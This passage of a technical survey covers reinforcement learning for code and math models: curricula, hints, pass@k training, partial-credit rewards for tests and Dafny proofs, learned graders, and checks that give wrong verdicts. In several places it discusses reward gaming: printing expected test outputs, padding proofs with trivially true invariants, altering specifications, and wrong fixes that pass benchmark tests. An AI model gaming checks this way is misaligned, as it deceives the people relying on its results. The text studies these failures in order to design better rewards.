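Some easy tasks didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which doesn't help when there are ten branches. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the average reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Mixing all four sizes worked, so a developer doesn't need to know which size is right.

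The easier tasks must require the same procedure as the hard one. A function that only has to read "45m" can drop the last letter, so practice on such inputs may not help with "1h30m". These experiments used one small model and one puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the results extend to math or code.

### Hints and repaired attempts

When a task has no easier version, training can give the generator some help with the task itself. An early example was the StepCoder curriculum, which started the model on partly written programs that it had to complete.

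*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes hints from the generator's own mistakes. If every attempt at a math problem fails, the program collects the wrong final answers, adds them to the prompt as answers to avoid, and samples another group of attempts. If attempts reached the length limit, the prompt also asks for shorter reasoning. Any correct attempts in the new group then replace some of the failures in the original one.

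Training raises the probability of these correct attempts given the original prompt, without the hint, and corrects for their having come from a different prompt. Like SDPO, this avoids the mismatch between training and later use in Thompson's fine-tuning proposal. With Qwen3-8B-Base, hints raised the average score on six math benchmarks over GRPO by 5.0 points for a single attempt and 10.0 points for several attempts. Hints also beat the same number of extra attempts without hints, by 7.3 and 10.0 points, so the gain did not come just from more sampling. A list of wrong answers suits math problems with short answers, and the natural equivalent for code would be an error message from the check.

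Guo and colleagues repaired failed attempts using the known answer. They adjusted the vectors that represent the first 80% of the reasoning tokens inside the model, without changing the model's weights. The adjustments made the correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely. The model then wrote a new ending. This produced at least one correct attempt for about 40% of the problems that had been unsolved after 32 attempts. They turned the adjusted vectors back into words and added the result to the group.

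When trained only on the unsolved problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 18.1% on four math benchmarks with repaired attempts and 14.7% with GRPO, compared with 16.1% before training. Doubling GRPO's group size from eight to 16 raised its average to 17.7% but took 66% more time, while repairing attempts took 24% more. Repairing attempts has two drawbacks. Many coding tasks have tests but no single known answer to aim for, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the repaired reasoning is sound.

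### Sudden jumps from unsolved to solved

Progress on a hard task can look abrupt, partly because each update adds very little to the pass rate when that rate is low. In the earlier example of a generator that can write only two functions, an average REINFORCE update raises p by an amount proportional to p²(1 − p)². Going from 0.1% to 1% therefore takes about eight times as many updates as going from 1% to 50%. On a chart, the pass rate would look flat for a long time and then climb steeply, even though the generator was improving all along.

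Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a model was about to solve a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and examined groups in which every attempt failed. On problems the model solved soon afterward, the failed attempts showed more uncertainty near the beginning. They measured this as the effective number of choices for the next token, averaged over the first 20% of an attempt and divided by the average for the whole attempt.

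Some of these jumps may be due to luck. In one set of runs, with 64 attempts per problem, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. A problem with a 1% chance of passing on each attempt has a 47% chance of at least one pass in 64, so it could switch between solved and unsolved without any change in the generator.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues used the signal to learn from failures alone. Their method, NAPO, is the same as GRPO for groups with a pass. In an all-fail group, it gives the attempt with the least early uncertainty an advantage of 0, the one with the most an advantage of −1, and the others values in between. This penalizes the most promising failures hardest, on the reasoning that a penalty can redirect the generator more easily where it is still uncertain. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 256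 attempts.

| Test problems | Before training | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

The gains over GRPO on the two AIME sets are three and two problems out of 30. A comparison with a uniform penalty gives clearer evidence that the grading matters. When every attempt in an all-fail group got an advantage of −0.1, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20 points lower than with NAPO. NAPO's lead over plain GRPO on that measure was less than 2 points, so penalizing all failures equally was much worse than ignoring them. A reward of −1 for every failure would have a similar effect in training without a baseline.

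### Whether training adds new abilities

In the table above, GRPO did worse than the untrained model on three of the four sets. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities after this training come from the original model and are limited by it. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, however, added new ways of reasoning.

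The arithmetic of all-fail groups may explain this, since GRPO can reinforce only solutions that the model samples. But pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A language model gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle produce any solution, and the limit of 256 attempts is arbitrary. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A program is much less likely to pass a good test suite by luck.

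Other studies found that training can go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training expands what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested families of artificial coding problems on which the original model failed in every one of many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, the trained models suddenly rose to near-perfect accuracy. Prakash and Buvanesh say the strategy behind this result resembles their own use of easier tasks.

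Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of teaching. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems before running GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models. On average, pass@256 on three math benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, the new models solved 226. They also failed in 38 cases that the original models had solved.

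The average for plain reinforcement learning combines large gains and large losses. The training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered a Llama model's on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The larger gains from the combined method are consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that a teacher's solutions add something new. The graph experiments are a stronger challenge to their work, because the model there went from no successes to solving most problems without any teacher. Easier tasks or a few examples seem to make this possible, and ordinary training on a fixed set of problems often lacks both.

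Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how training had changed Qwen3-4B-Base. They ran the original and trained models side by side and compared each model's most likely next token. When the two differed, about 4% of the time, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they sampled from the original. The table gives the results on 120 AIME problems.

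| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage over the original model disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the combination kept nearly all of the single-attempt gain and solved more problems than the trained model at 256 attempts. It also solved more than the original model at 256, though that difference could be due to chance.

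Simple substitutes for training did not work as well. Making the original model favor its most likely outputs more strongly gave no consistent gain on AIME, so training did more than exaggerate existing preferences. Forcing the model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered about a third of the improvement. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. About three quarters of the useful changes were to ordinary words. The trained model had apparently learned which choice to make in a particular context. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove it could reason in ways the original could not.

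### Loss of variety

The trained model in that study had also become repetitive. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the original model averaged 15.6 different openings and the trained model averaged 3.2.

A pass/fail reward tends to have this effect even when it treats all correct solutions equally. Suppose a generator writes one correct solution with probability 20%, another with probability 5%, and fails otherwise. The first solution comes up four times as often, so it gets four times as much reinforcement. If each output has its own weight and training follows the exact policy gradient until the pass probability p reaches 95%, the first solution rises to about 91% and the second falls to about 4%. The ratio between them grows from 4:1 to about 23:1.

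The change does little harm on that task, but the rarer approach may be the only one that works on another. Suppose training raises the success probability on one task from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The loss also affects training, because a generator that keeps repeating one approach will produce more all-fail groups on tasks where that approach doesn't work. Sampling more randomly does not reliably fix this. Zhang and colleagues tried three sampling temperatures, which control the randomness, and none closed the gap with the combination at 256 attempts.

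### Rewarding pass@k

If a developer plans to sample several outputs and keep one that passes, training can aim at that directly. The chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give its gradient as

∇pass@k = k (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case in which one more pass makes a difference. With k = 8, a task's weight is about 7.5 at p = 0.01, 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on hard tasks and nearly stops on a task once attempts at it pass half the time.

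Stopping early also preserves some variety. In the example with two correct solutions, the ratio between them is only about 6 to 1 when p reaches 50%. But on a single task, the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one, so it slows the loss of variety without reversing it. The pass@k gradient doesn't help with an all-fail group either, because the estimate of ∇p is still zero however large the weight. Best-of-N fine-tuning has the same aim and had no success on the hard graphs.

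Training for pass@8 makes the first attempt less reliable, because it gives almost no reward for improving on a task the generator already passes half the time. A milder option is to multiply GRPO's advantages by the share of the group that failed. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The second term is largest at p = 0.5, so it favors keeping some probability on other outputs, but a task passed half the time still gets half its usual weight. This option is therefore better than training for pass@8 when the generator's first output has to work.

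## Partial credit for outputs that fail

A pass/fail reward gives every failed attempt the same score, although one may be a line away from working and another may not run at all. *Partial credit* is a reward between fail and pass for an artifact that meets some of the requirements. CodeRL's four reward levels were an early form of it. Partial credit can come from the check, such as a count of the tests passed, or from a second model that grades failed work. Either kind lets the generator learn from a group of attempts that all fail, but it helps only if the scores rank those attempts sensibly.

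### The share of tests passed

The simplest scheme rewards a program with the fraction of its tests it passes. The duration function that failed only on the empty string would get 0.95, and the one that isn't valid Python would still get 0. A group then gives a signal whenever two of its programs have different scores.

The share of tests passed can mislead because it counts every test equally. Suppose 18 of the 20 tests are easy and use a single unit, such as "45m", and the other two are hard and combine units, such as "1h30m". One program reads the first number and unit and ignores the rest, so it passes only the easy tests and scores 0.90. Another handles combined units but doesn't recognize "s" for seconds, which four of the easy tests use. It passes both hard tests and 14 easy ones and scores 0.80, even though it needs only a small fix and the first program needs a different design.

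If a group contains seven copies of the first program and one of the second, then after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each of the seven has an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65. These are the same values they would get if seven had passed and one had failed. Training therefore strongly discourages the only program that can read "1h30m". A pass/fail reward would have given all eight an advantage of zero.

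Real test suites are often this lopsided. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled programs from Qwen3-8B and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. In TACO, a collection of programming problems, 53% of the problems had test suites in which more than 90% of the tests were easy. The figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. Tests of medium difficulty also tended to become easy during training.

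Wang and colleagues then trained the model on about 7,400 problems, with ten attempts per problem and up to four turns per attempt to correct the code. With a pass/fail reward, 60–70% of the groups of attempts gave no signal for most of the run. Rewarding the share of tests passed reduced that figure substantially, but the resulting model did worse on three of five benchmarks than the one trained with pass/fail.

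### Giving hard tests more weight

Wang and colleagues call the problem *cardinality bias*. Easy tests make up most of the group's average score because there are so many of them, so a program can beat the average by passing a few more easy tests than usual. The bias comes from easy tests that some attempts fail, like the four with seconds. A test that every attempt passes doesn't contribute to it, because the test adds the same amount to every score and subtracting the average removes that amount.

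Their remedy gives each test j its own weight:

weight = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N̂(ρⱼ) + δ)

Here ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass test j, and N̂(ρⱼ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar share. They set α to 2, and δ is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. The numerator gives hard tests more weight, and the denominator splits the weight among tests of similar difficulty, so a large cluster of easy tests counts about as much as a single easy test. In the group of eight duration functions, the program that passes only easy tests now scores 0.17, and the one that passes the hard tests scores 0.89.

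The numerator alone would also have reversed that ranking, but it isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones, in which one program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy and 5 hard. With only the numerator, the first program still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85. Dividing by N̂ changes the scores to 0.135 and 0.41, which puts the second program ahead.

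They tested the reweighted score alone and combined with a pass/fail reward. The combined versions also gave slightly more reward for solving a problem in fewer turns, so the table includes a pass/fail reward with the same adjustment. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Reward | HumanEval-Plus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
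| Pass/fail | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Pass/fail, fewer turns preferred | 91.6 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Share of tests | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Reweighted share | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Pass/fail plus share | 92.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Pass/fail plus reweighted share | 93.1 | 62.5 | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The full method's largest gain over pass/fail was 8.8 points on Codeforces, a set of contest problems. About three of those points came from the preference for fewer turns. Rewarding the plain share of tests passed added little over the pass/fail reward with that preference, while the reweighted share improved all five scores. The average benefit was 1.26 points when the model had one turn per attempt, compared with 3.12 points when it had four.

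### Partial credit for a proof

Program verifiers offer a different kind of partial credit. A verifier such as Dafny splits the claim that a program meets its specification into separate *proof obligations*, such as showing that the result is right or that every loop ends. The verifier usually needs annotations, most importantly *loop invariants*, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. When an attempt fails, the error messages identify the obligations that remain unproved.

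Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, turned these messages into a reward. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions (what must hold when a function finishes), preconditions (what must hold when other code calls it), safety (such as staying within an array's bounds), loop invariants, and termination. If a task has N obligations in a category and the verifier reports e failures, the category's score is

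r = max(0, N − e) / N

The partial score is a weighted average of r over the categories that the task contains. A full proof adds a bonus of 2, so a verified program scores between 2 and 3 and a failed one between 0 and 1, before an audit subtracts points from programs that alter the specification or assume what they should prove. A program that doesn't compile produces no proof errors, so the formula would give it the maximum partial score of 1. Ma and colleagues therefore set its score to 0.

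The weights address the same problem as the weights on tests. When the generator writes both the code and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety obligations 0.5. Suppose a task has three of each. A program that proves only the safety obligations scores 0.33, and one that proves only two of the postconditions scores 0.44. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.33, and training would favor the first program, which has no evidence that its result is right.

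Ma and colleagues take the counts N from the task and fix them before the generator writes anything. Otherwise, the generator could raise its reward by adding obligations that are easy to prove. For example, the loop invariant "true" always holds. If the reward counted every obligation in the submitted program, a program with three unproved postconditions and 17 such invariants would have 17 of its 20 obligations proved, or 85%.

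Ma and colleagues use two kinds of task. In code generation, the generator gets a specification and writes the program and its annotations. In annotation repair, it gets a correct program and writes only the annotations. The specification doesn't list the intermediate facts that a proof needs, so for annotation repair Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof and use them as *hidden probes*. The training program inserts each fact into the submitted program as an assertion, and the verifier tries to prove it from the generator's own annotations.

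A probe has to be a separate assertion. A verifier may assume a loop's invariants while it checks that the loop preserves them, so a probe inserted as an invariant could be assumed in its own proof. In a test with meaningless annotations, most probes passed when inserted as invariants, and using separate assertions cut the pass rate by about two-thirds. Ma and colleagues also removed every probe that the verifier could prove without annotations, which left most repair tasks in DafnyBench, their main set of programs, with no probes.

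### When partial credit pays

To measure the effect of this reward, Ma and colleagues also trained the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, keeping the other settings the same. The table shows the share of unseen DafnyBench tasks that each version verified.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
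| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference to annotation repair but a large difference to code generation. In the code generation runs, a second model, trained on annotation repair with the same reward as the run, could rewrite the annotations of each submission. The difference between these second models doesn't explain the gap, because code generation with partial credit reached 88.7% even without one. But the two rewards also differ in their penalties and bonus, so the 22.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the partial score alone.

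Ma and colleagues attribute the result to groups in which every attempt fails, because only the partial score can rank those attempts. But the untrained model had nearly the same average success rate on both kinds of task. Code generation may have had more tasks that the model always failed, balanced by more that it always solved.

The partial score may also be less informative in annotation repair. The program is already correct, and one missing invariant can block much of the proof, so many failures may get similar scores, especially without probes. When the generator writes the program too, one failed attempt may satisfy much more of the specification than another. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it suggests that even when the success rate is low, partial credit helps only if the failures differ in ways the score can measure.

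Another of their rewards, used for bug fixes in real software projects, keeps easy tests from earning credit. A patch earned the share of failing tests that it repaired, minus the share of previously passing tests that it broke, plus a bonus for a complete fix, so tests that passed before the patch could only lower its score. The model fixed 59.6% of unseen bugs before this training and 72.5% after it, but this result does not compare the reward with a pass/fail reward.

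### Learned graders

Some checks return only pass or fail, and even a detailed error message may not show how close an artifact came to passing. Thompson proposes that the Coach, the language model that advises the generator between retries, also estimate this by giving each failed artifact a score between 0 and 1. An artifact with the right algorithm but a syntax error might get a high score, which would let the generator improve before any artifact passes. Thompson lists this as future research and did not test it.

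If the Coach's score is added to Thompson's +1 and −1, a failed artifact gets at most 0 and a passing one at least 1, so the Coach can't make a failure score higher than a success. But when every artifact in a group fails, only the Coach's scores distinguish them. GRPO's rescaling would then let a slight and possibly mistaken preference of the Coach determine the whole update, as with the small formatting bonus in the duration example.

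*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went further and replaced the tests with a grader during reinforcement learning. The grader was trained on pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that didn't. When the generator was trained, code that didn't parse got 0 and all other code got a positive score. The table shows average success on four coding benchmarks.

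| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Pass/fail on tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| SkyworkRM, a general grader | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM, an older code grader | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| *CodeScaler* | 38.6% | 43.4% |

*CodeScaler*'s grader outperformed the tests even though it scored the correct program higher in only 87.9% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect program. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores, which can distinguish between two failing programs. The older graders also gave fine scores but did worse than the tests, so the scores must also be accurate.

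A grader can also score programs for problems that have no tests. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues added 20,000 such problems to the original 24,000, the smaller model's average rose from 38.6% to 39.6%. The grader still depended on tests indirectly, because its training pairs came from test results.

*FLARE* (2026) keeps the pass/fail reward of 1 or 0 and adds a grader's score to it for every attempt. The grader, a 4-billion-parameter model, labels each step of a software agent's work as safe, a minor risk or a critical risk. The training program converts the labels into numbers and averages them over the attempt to get the score. On four software-repair benchmarks, this raised the average success rate from 37.8% with pass/fail alone to 41.2%. The score was a rough guide to success, since a passing attempt scored higher than a failing one about 76% of the time.

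*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both passes and failures, and uses a grader only when every attempt in the group fails. The grader scores each step of the reasoning, and a step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The method then normalizes these credits across the group, as GRPO does with rewards.

They trained on math problems, and their results show why it matters when the grader is used. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score on six math benchmarks.

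| Reward | Grader always used | Grader used only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One grader score for the whole attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

GRPO without a grader averaged 24.8%. Both kinds of grading therefore hurt performance when they replaced the check and improved it when they only supplemented the check. The gain was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 42.0% to 43.6%. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and uses no grader, reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so part of the improvement may be possible without grading.

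This arrangement uses the grader on the hardest tasks, where Agrawal and colleagues found grader scores least reliable. Correct solutions mostly got high scores on an easier set of problems, but many got low scores on a harder set. When they trained a model on problems it could rarely solve, using a grader's score for the whole attempt as the reward, the score rose quickly but the share of correct answers barely changed.

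### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide learning, but the learner may pursue the added rewards at the expense of the task. For example, an agent that gets a reward for each step toward a goal and no penalty for steps away from it can collect more reward by walking in circles than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures in reward shaping to rewards that lack a particular form. Let Φ be a *potential*, any function that assigns a number to each state. For a language model, a state is the text so far, and Φ could be an estimate of how promising it is. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ should be

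F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, which is often 1 for language models. Adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged.

The form works because the intermediate potentials cancel when the added rewards are summed. Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the prompt, changes to 0.5 and then 0.3 as the generator writes, and is 0 once the attempt is over. With γ = 1, the added rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.3, which sum to −0.2. Every attempt at the task starts at 0.2 and ends at 0, so every total reward changes by −0.2 and the ranking of attempts stays the same.

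For the same reason, such a reward can't help GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO compares only the attempts' total rewards, and the added reward changes each total by the same amount. The added reward can help a method that credits each step separately. VinePPO's step credits have this form, with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

None of the partial-credit schemes described here meets the condition, because they all give different totals to attempts with the same verdict. But they don't always change which policy is best. If the reward is the share of tests passed, for example, a program that passes every test gets the highest possible score, so a generator that could always write one would still be best.

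Real generators have to choose among imperfect options. Suppose a generator can learn one of two approaches to a task. A cautious approach always passes 90% of the tests. An ambitious one passes all of them 30% of the time and half of them otherwise, for an average of 65%. A pass/fail reward favors the ambitious approach, by 0.30 to 0, while a reward equal to the share of tests passed favors the cautious one, by 0.90 to 0.65. Adding a bonus of 2 to that share for a full pass, as in Ma and colleagues' reward, favors the ambitious approach again, by 1.25 to 0.90.

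A weaker requirement is that no failed attempt should score higher than a passing one. Most of the schemes meet it:

| Scheme | Can a failure outscore a pass? |
|---|---|
| Share of tests, plain or reweighted | No, because passing every test gives the maximum |
| Ma and colleagues | No, because a failure scores at most 1 and a valid proof at least 2 |
| Thompson's Coach | No, if its score is added to +1 and −1 |
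| *VeriGate* | No, because it uses the grader only when nothing passes |
| *FLARE* | Yes, if the grader's scores differ by more than 1 |
| *CodeScaler* | Yes, because the grader replaces the check |

### The case for all-or-nothing rewards

Some developers avoid partial credit. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), who trained the 14-billion-parameter coding model DeepCoder, gave a program 1 if it passed every test they ran and 0 otherwise. They argued that a reward of K/N for passing K of N tests encourages a model to solve only the simple cases or to print the expected answers to tests it has seen. An all-or-nothing reward also trains the model directly to increase p, the chance that it produces a program that passes.

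Zhu, Zhou and colleagues add that a program that passes most of its tests may contain further errors that the tests don't cover. They compared two versions of their grader. One learned to prefer programs that had passed every test, and the other counted a program as good if it had passed more than 70% of them. After reinforcement learning, the strict version led to an average of 38.6%, against 37.9% for the other.

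The strict version's lead in that average came mainly from MBPP, a set of short and fairly easy problems, where it scored 75.9% against 71.1%. It was also slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, by 24.8% to 24.2%. The looser version did better on CodeContests, by 35.0% to 33.9%, and on Codeforces, by 21.4% to 19.6%. Full solutions were rarest on Codeforces and most common on MBPP, which is some evidence that partial credit is most useful where full solutions are rare. The evidence is weak, because most of the differences are small and the strict version led on LiveCodeBench, where full solutions were rarer than on CodeContests.

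The evidence for including a pass/fail reward is stronger than the evidence for using it alone. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding a pass/fail reward to one based on the share of tests passed improved results on all five benchmarks, whether the share was plain or reweighted. On Codeforces, results rose from 29.4% to 35.8% with the plain share and from 37.6% to 40.4% with the reweighted share.

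## Checks that give wrong verdicts

A check gives a *false positive* when a wrong artifact passes and a *false negative* when a right one fails. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty string will pass duration functions that crash on one, and a suite that expects the wrong error message will fail correct functions. Training rewards whatever passes, so both kinds of mistake affect the generator's weights. The damage depends on how often the mistakes happen and whether they are random.

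### How random errors shrink the signal

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong artifacts that pass, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of right artifacts that fail. With an imperfect check, the chance that an attempt is right differs from the chance that it passes. Let p now be the chance that it is right and q the chance that it passes. Then

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR = FPR + Jp, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

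J, or *Youden's index*, is the pass rate of correct artifacts minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a coin flip.

Training follows the gradient of q, because it sees only the verdicts. If errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the attempt is right, both rates are constants and

∇q = J∇p

The average update is therefore J times what it would be with a perfect check. It is zero when J = 0 and points in the opposite direction when J is negative.

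Suppose a check passes 5% of wrong outputs and fails 20% of correct ones, and the generator is right 2% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct, and 16 of those pass. The other 980 are wrong, and 49 of those pass. Only 16 of the 65 rewarded attempts, about a quarter, are correct.

The average update still favors right attempts, because they receive an average reward of 0.80 and wrong ones receive 0.05, a difference (J) of 0.75. The average across all attempts is 0.065, so right attempts average 0.735 above it and wrong ones 0.015 below it. Training reinforces the 49 wrong attempts that pass, but it discourages the other 931.

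However, the individual updates are much noisier. About 42% of groups of eight attempts contain a pass, but only about 12% contain a correct pass.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, σ, which changes the size of the effect. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)). In the example, false positives raise σ from 0.14 to 0.25, and the average update falls to about 43% of its error-free size in very large groups and about 71% in groups of eight.

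### Measured error rates

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi found that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a much larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite makes mistakes too. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from real software projects, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure counts tasks with at least one such fix, so it isn't a false positive rate.

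SWE-bench Verified also has tests that reject correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because many of the tests OpenAI audited had this flaw and models had seen some of the problems in training.

Tests written by language models often reject correct code. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. A developer with a trusted solution can catch such tests by running them on it, as Jin and colleagues did in training.

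Programs that compare a math answer with a reference answer also tend to reject correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025, *TinyV*) sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and used two language models to review the 226,000 answers that a commonly used program had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. The most common causes were words in the answer and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

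The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, while the FNR is a share of correct ones. If nearly all the other answers were accepted and correct, the FNR would be about 10%, within the 7–14% that Gupta and Joshi give for math matchers in general. The figure rises to 42–65% on general science questions.

Replacing the matcher with a language model can produce more false positives. The table shows error rates from the survey and J calculated from them.

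| Check | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model's figures come from a different set of answers, in which the errors were artificial, so the figures are not directly comparable with the other two.

Proof checkers reliably verify proofs, but the formal statement being proved may not match the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five benchmarks for the proof checker Lean produced 4,833 findings. Some formal statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

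The risk is greater when a program also translates the problem into formal language. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained models on math problems without reference answers. Their system took the most common answer in each group, translated into Lean the claim that this answer was correct, and searched for a proof. A failure could mean that the answer was wrong, the translation was bad, or the search had missed a proof. Gupta and Joshi give the system's precision as 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

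### Time limits and unstable tests

A time limit produces a false negative when it stops a correct program that the task allows to be slow. For example, if a correct duration function takes 0.9 seconds on its slowest test on an idle machine, it passes a one-second limit there but may fail on a busy machine. If the task requires speed, failing a slow program is correct.

Unstable tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a slow network or a dependence on the current time. Small failure rates add up when a program must pass every test. If each of 20 tests fails a correct program 1% of the time, the false negative rate is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Running each failed test once more and accepting a pass on either run lowers this rate to about 0.2%, if the failures are independent. Reruns also give faulty programs that fail only occasionally another chance to pass.

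The generator's length limit can have a similar effect. The software that Rad and colleagues used gave zero reward to every attempt that ran out of tokens, even if its reasoning was leading to a correct program. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving such attempts out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. *iCoder-27B* addresses a related problem by giving a separate value to attempts without a verdict, since a test that could not run gives no evidence about the code.

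### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the J analysis by flipping verdicts at random. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, using groups of eight attempts and no drift penalty. They ran each setting five times and tested the models on 594 other problems with unflipped verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
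|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, training improved the model when J was above 0 and harmed it when J was below 0. A check that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, but one slightly worse than random guessing left it almost unable to solve the problems.

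False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, probably because most attempts were wrong, so a high FPR corrupted many more verdicts than a high FNR did. At p = 12.8% in groups of eight, GRPO's average update is about 33% of its error-free size with only false negatives and about 27% with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what happened.

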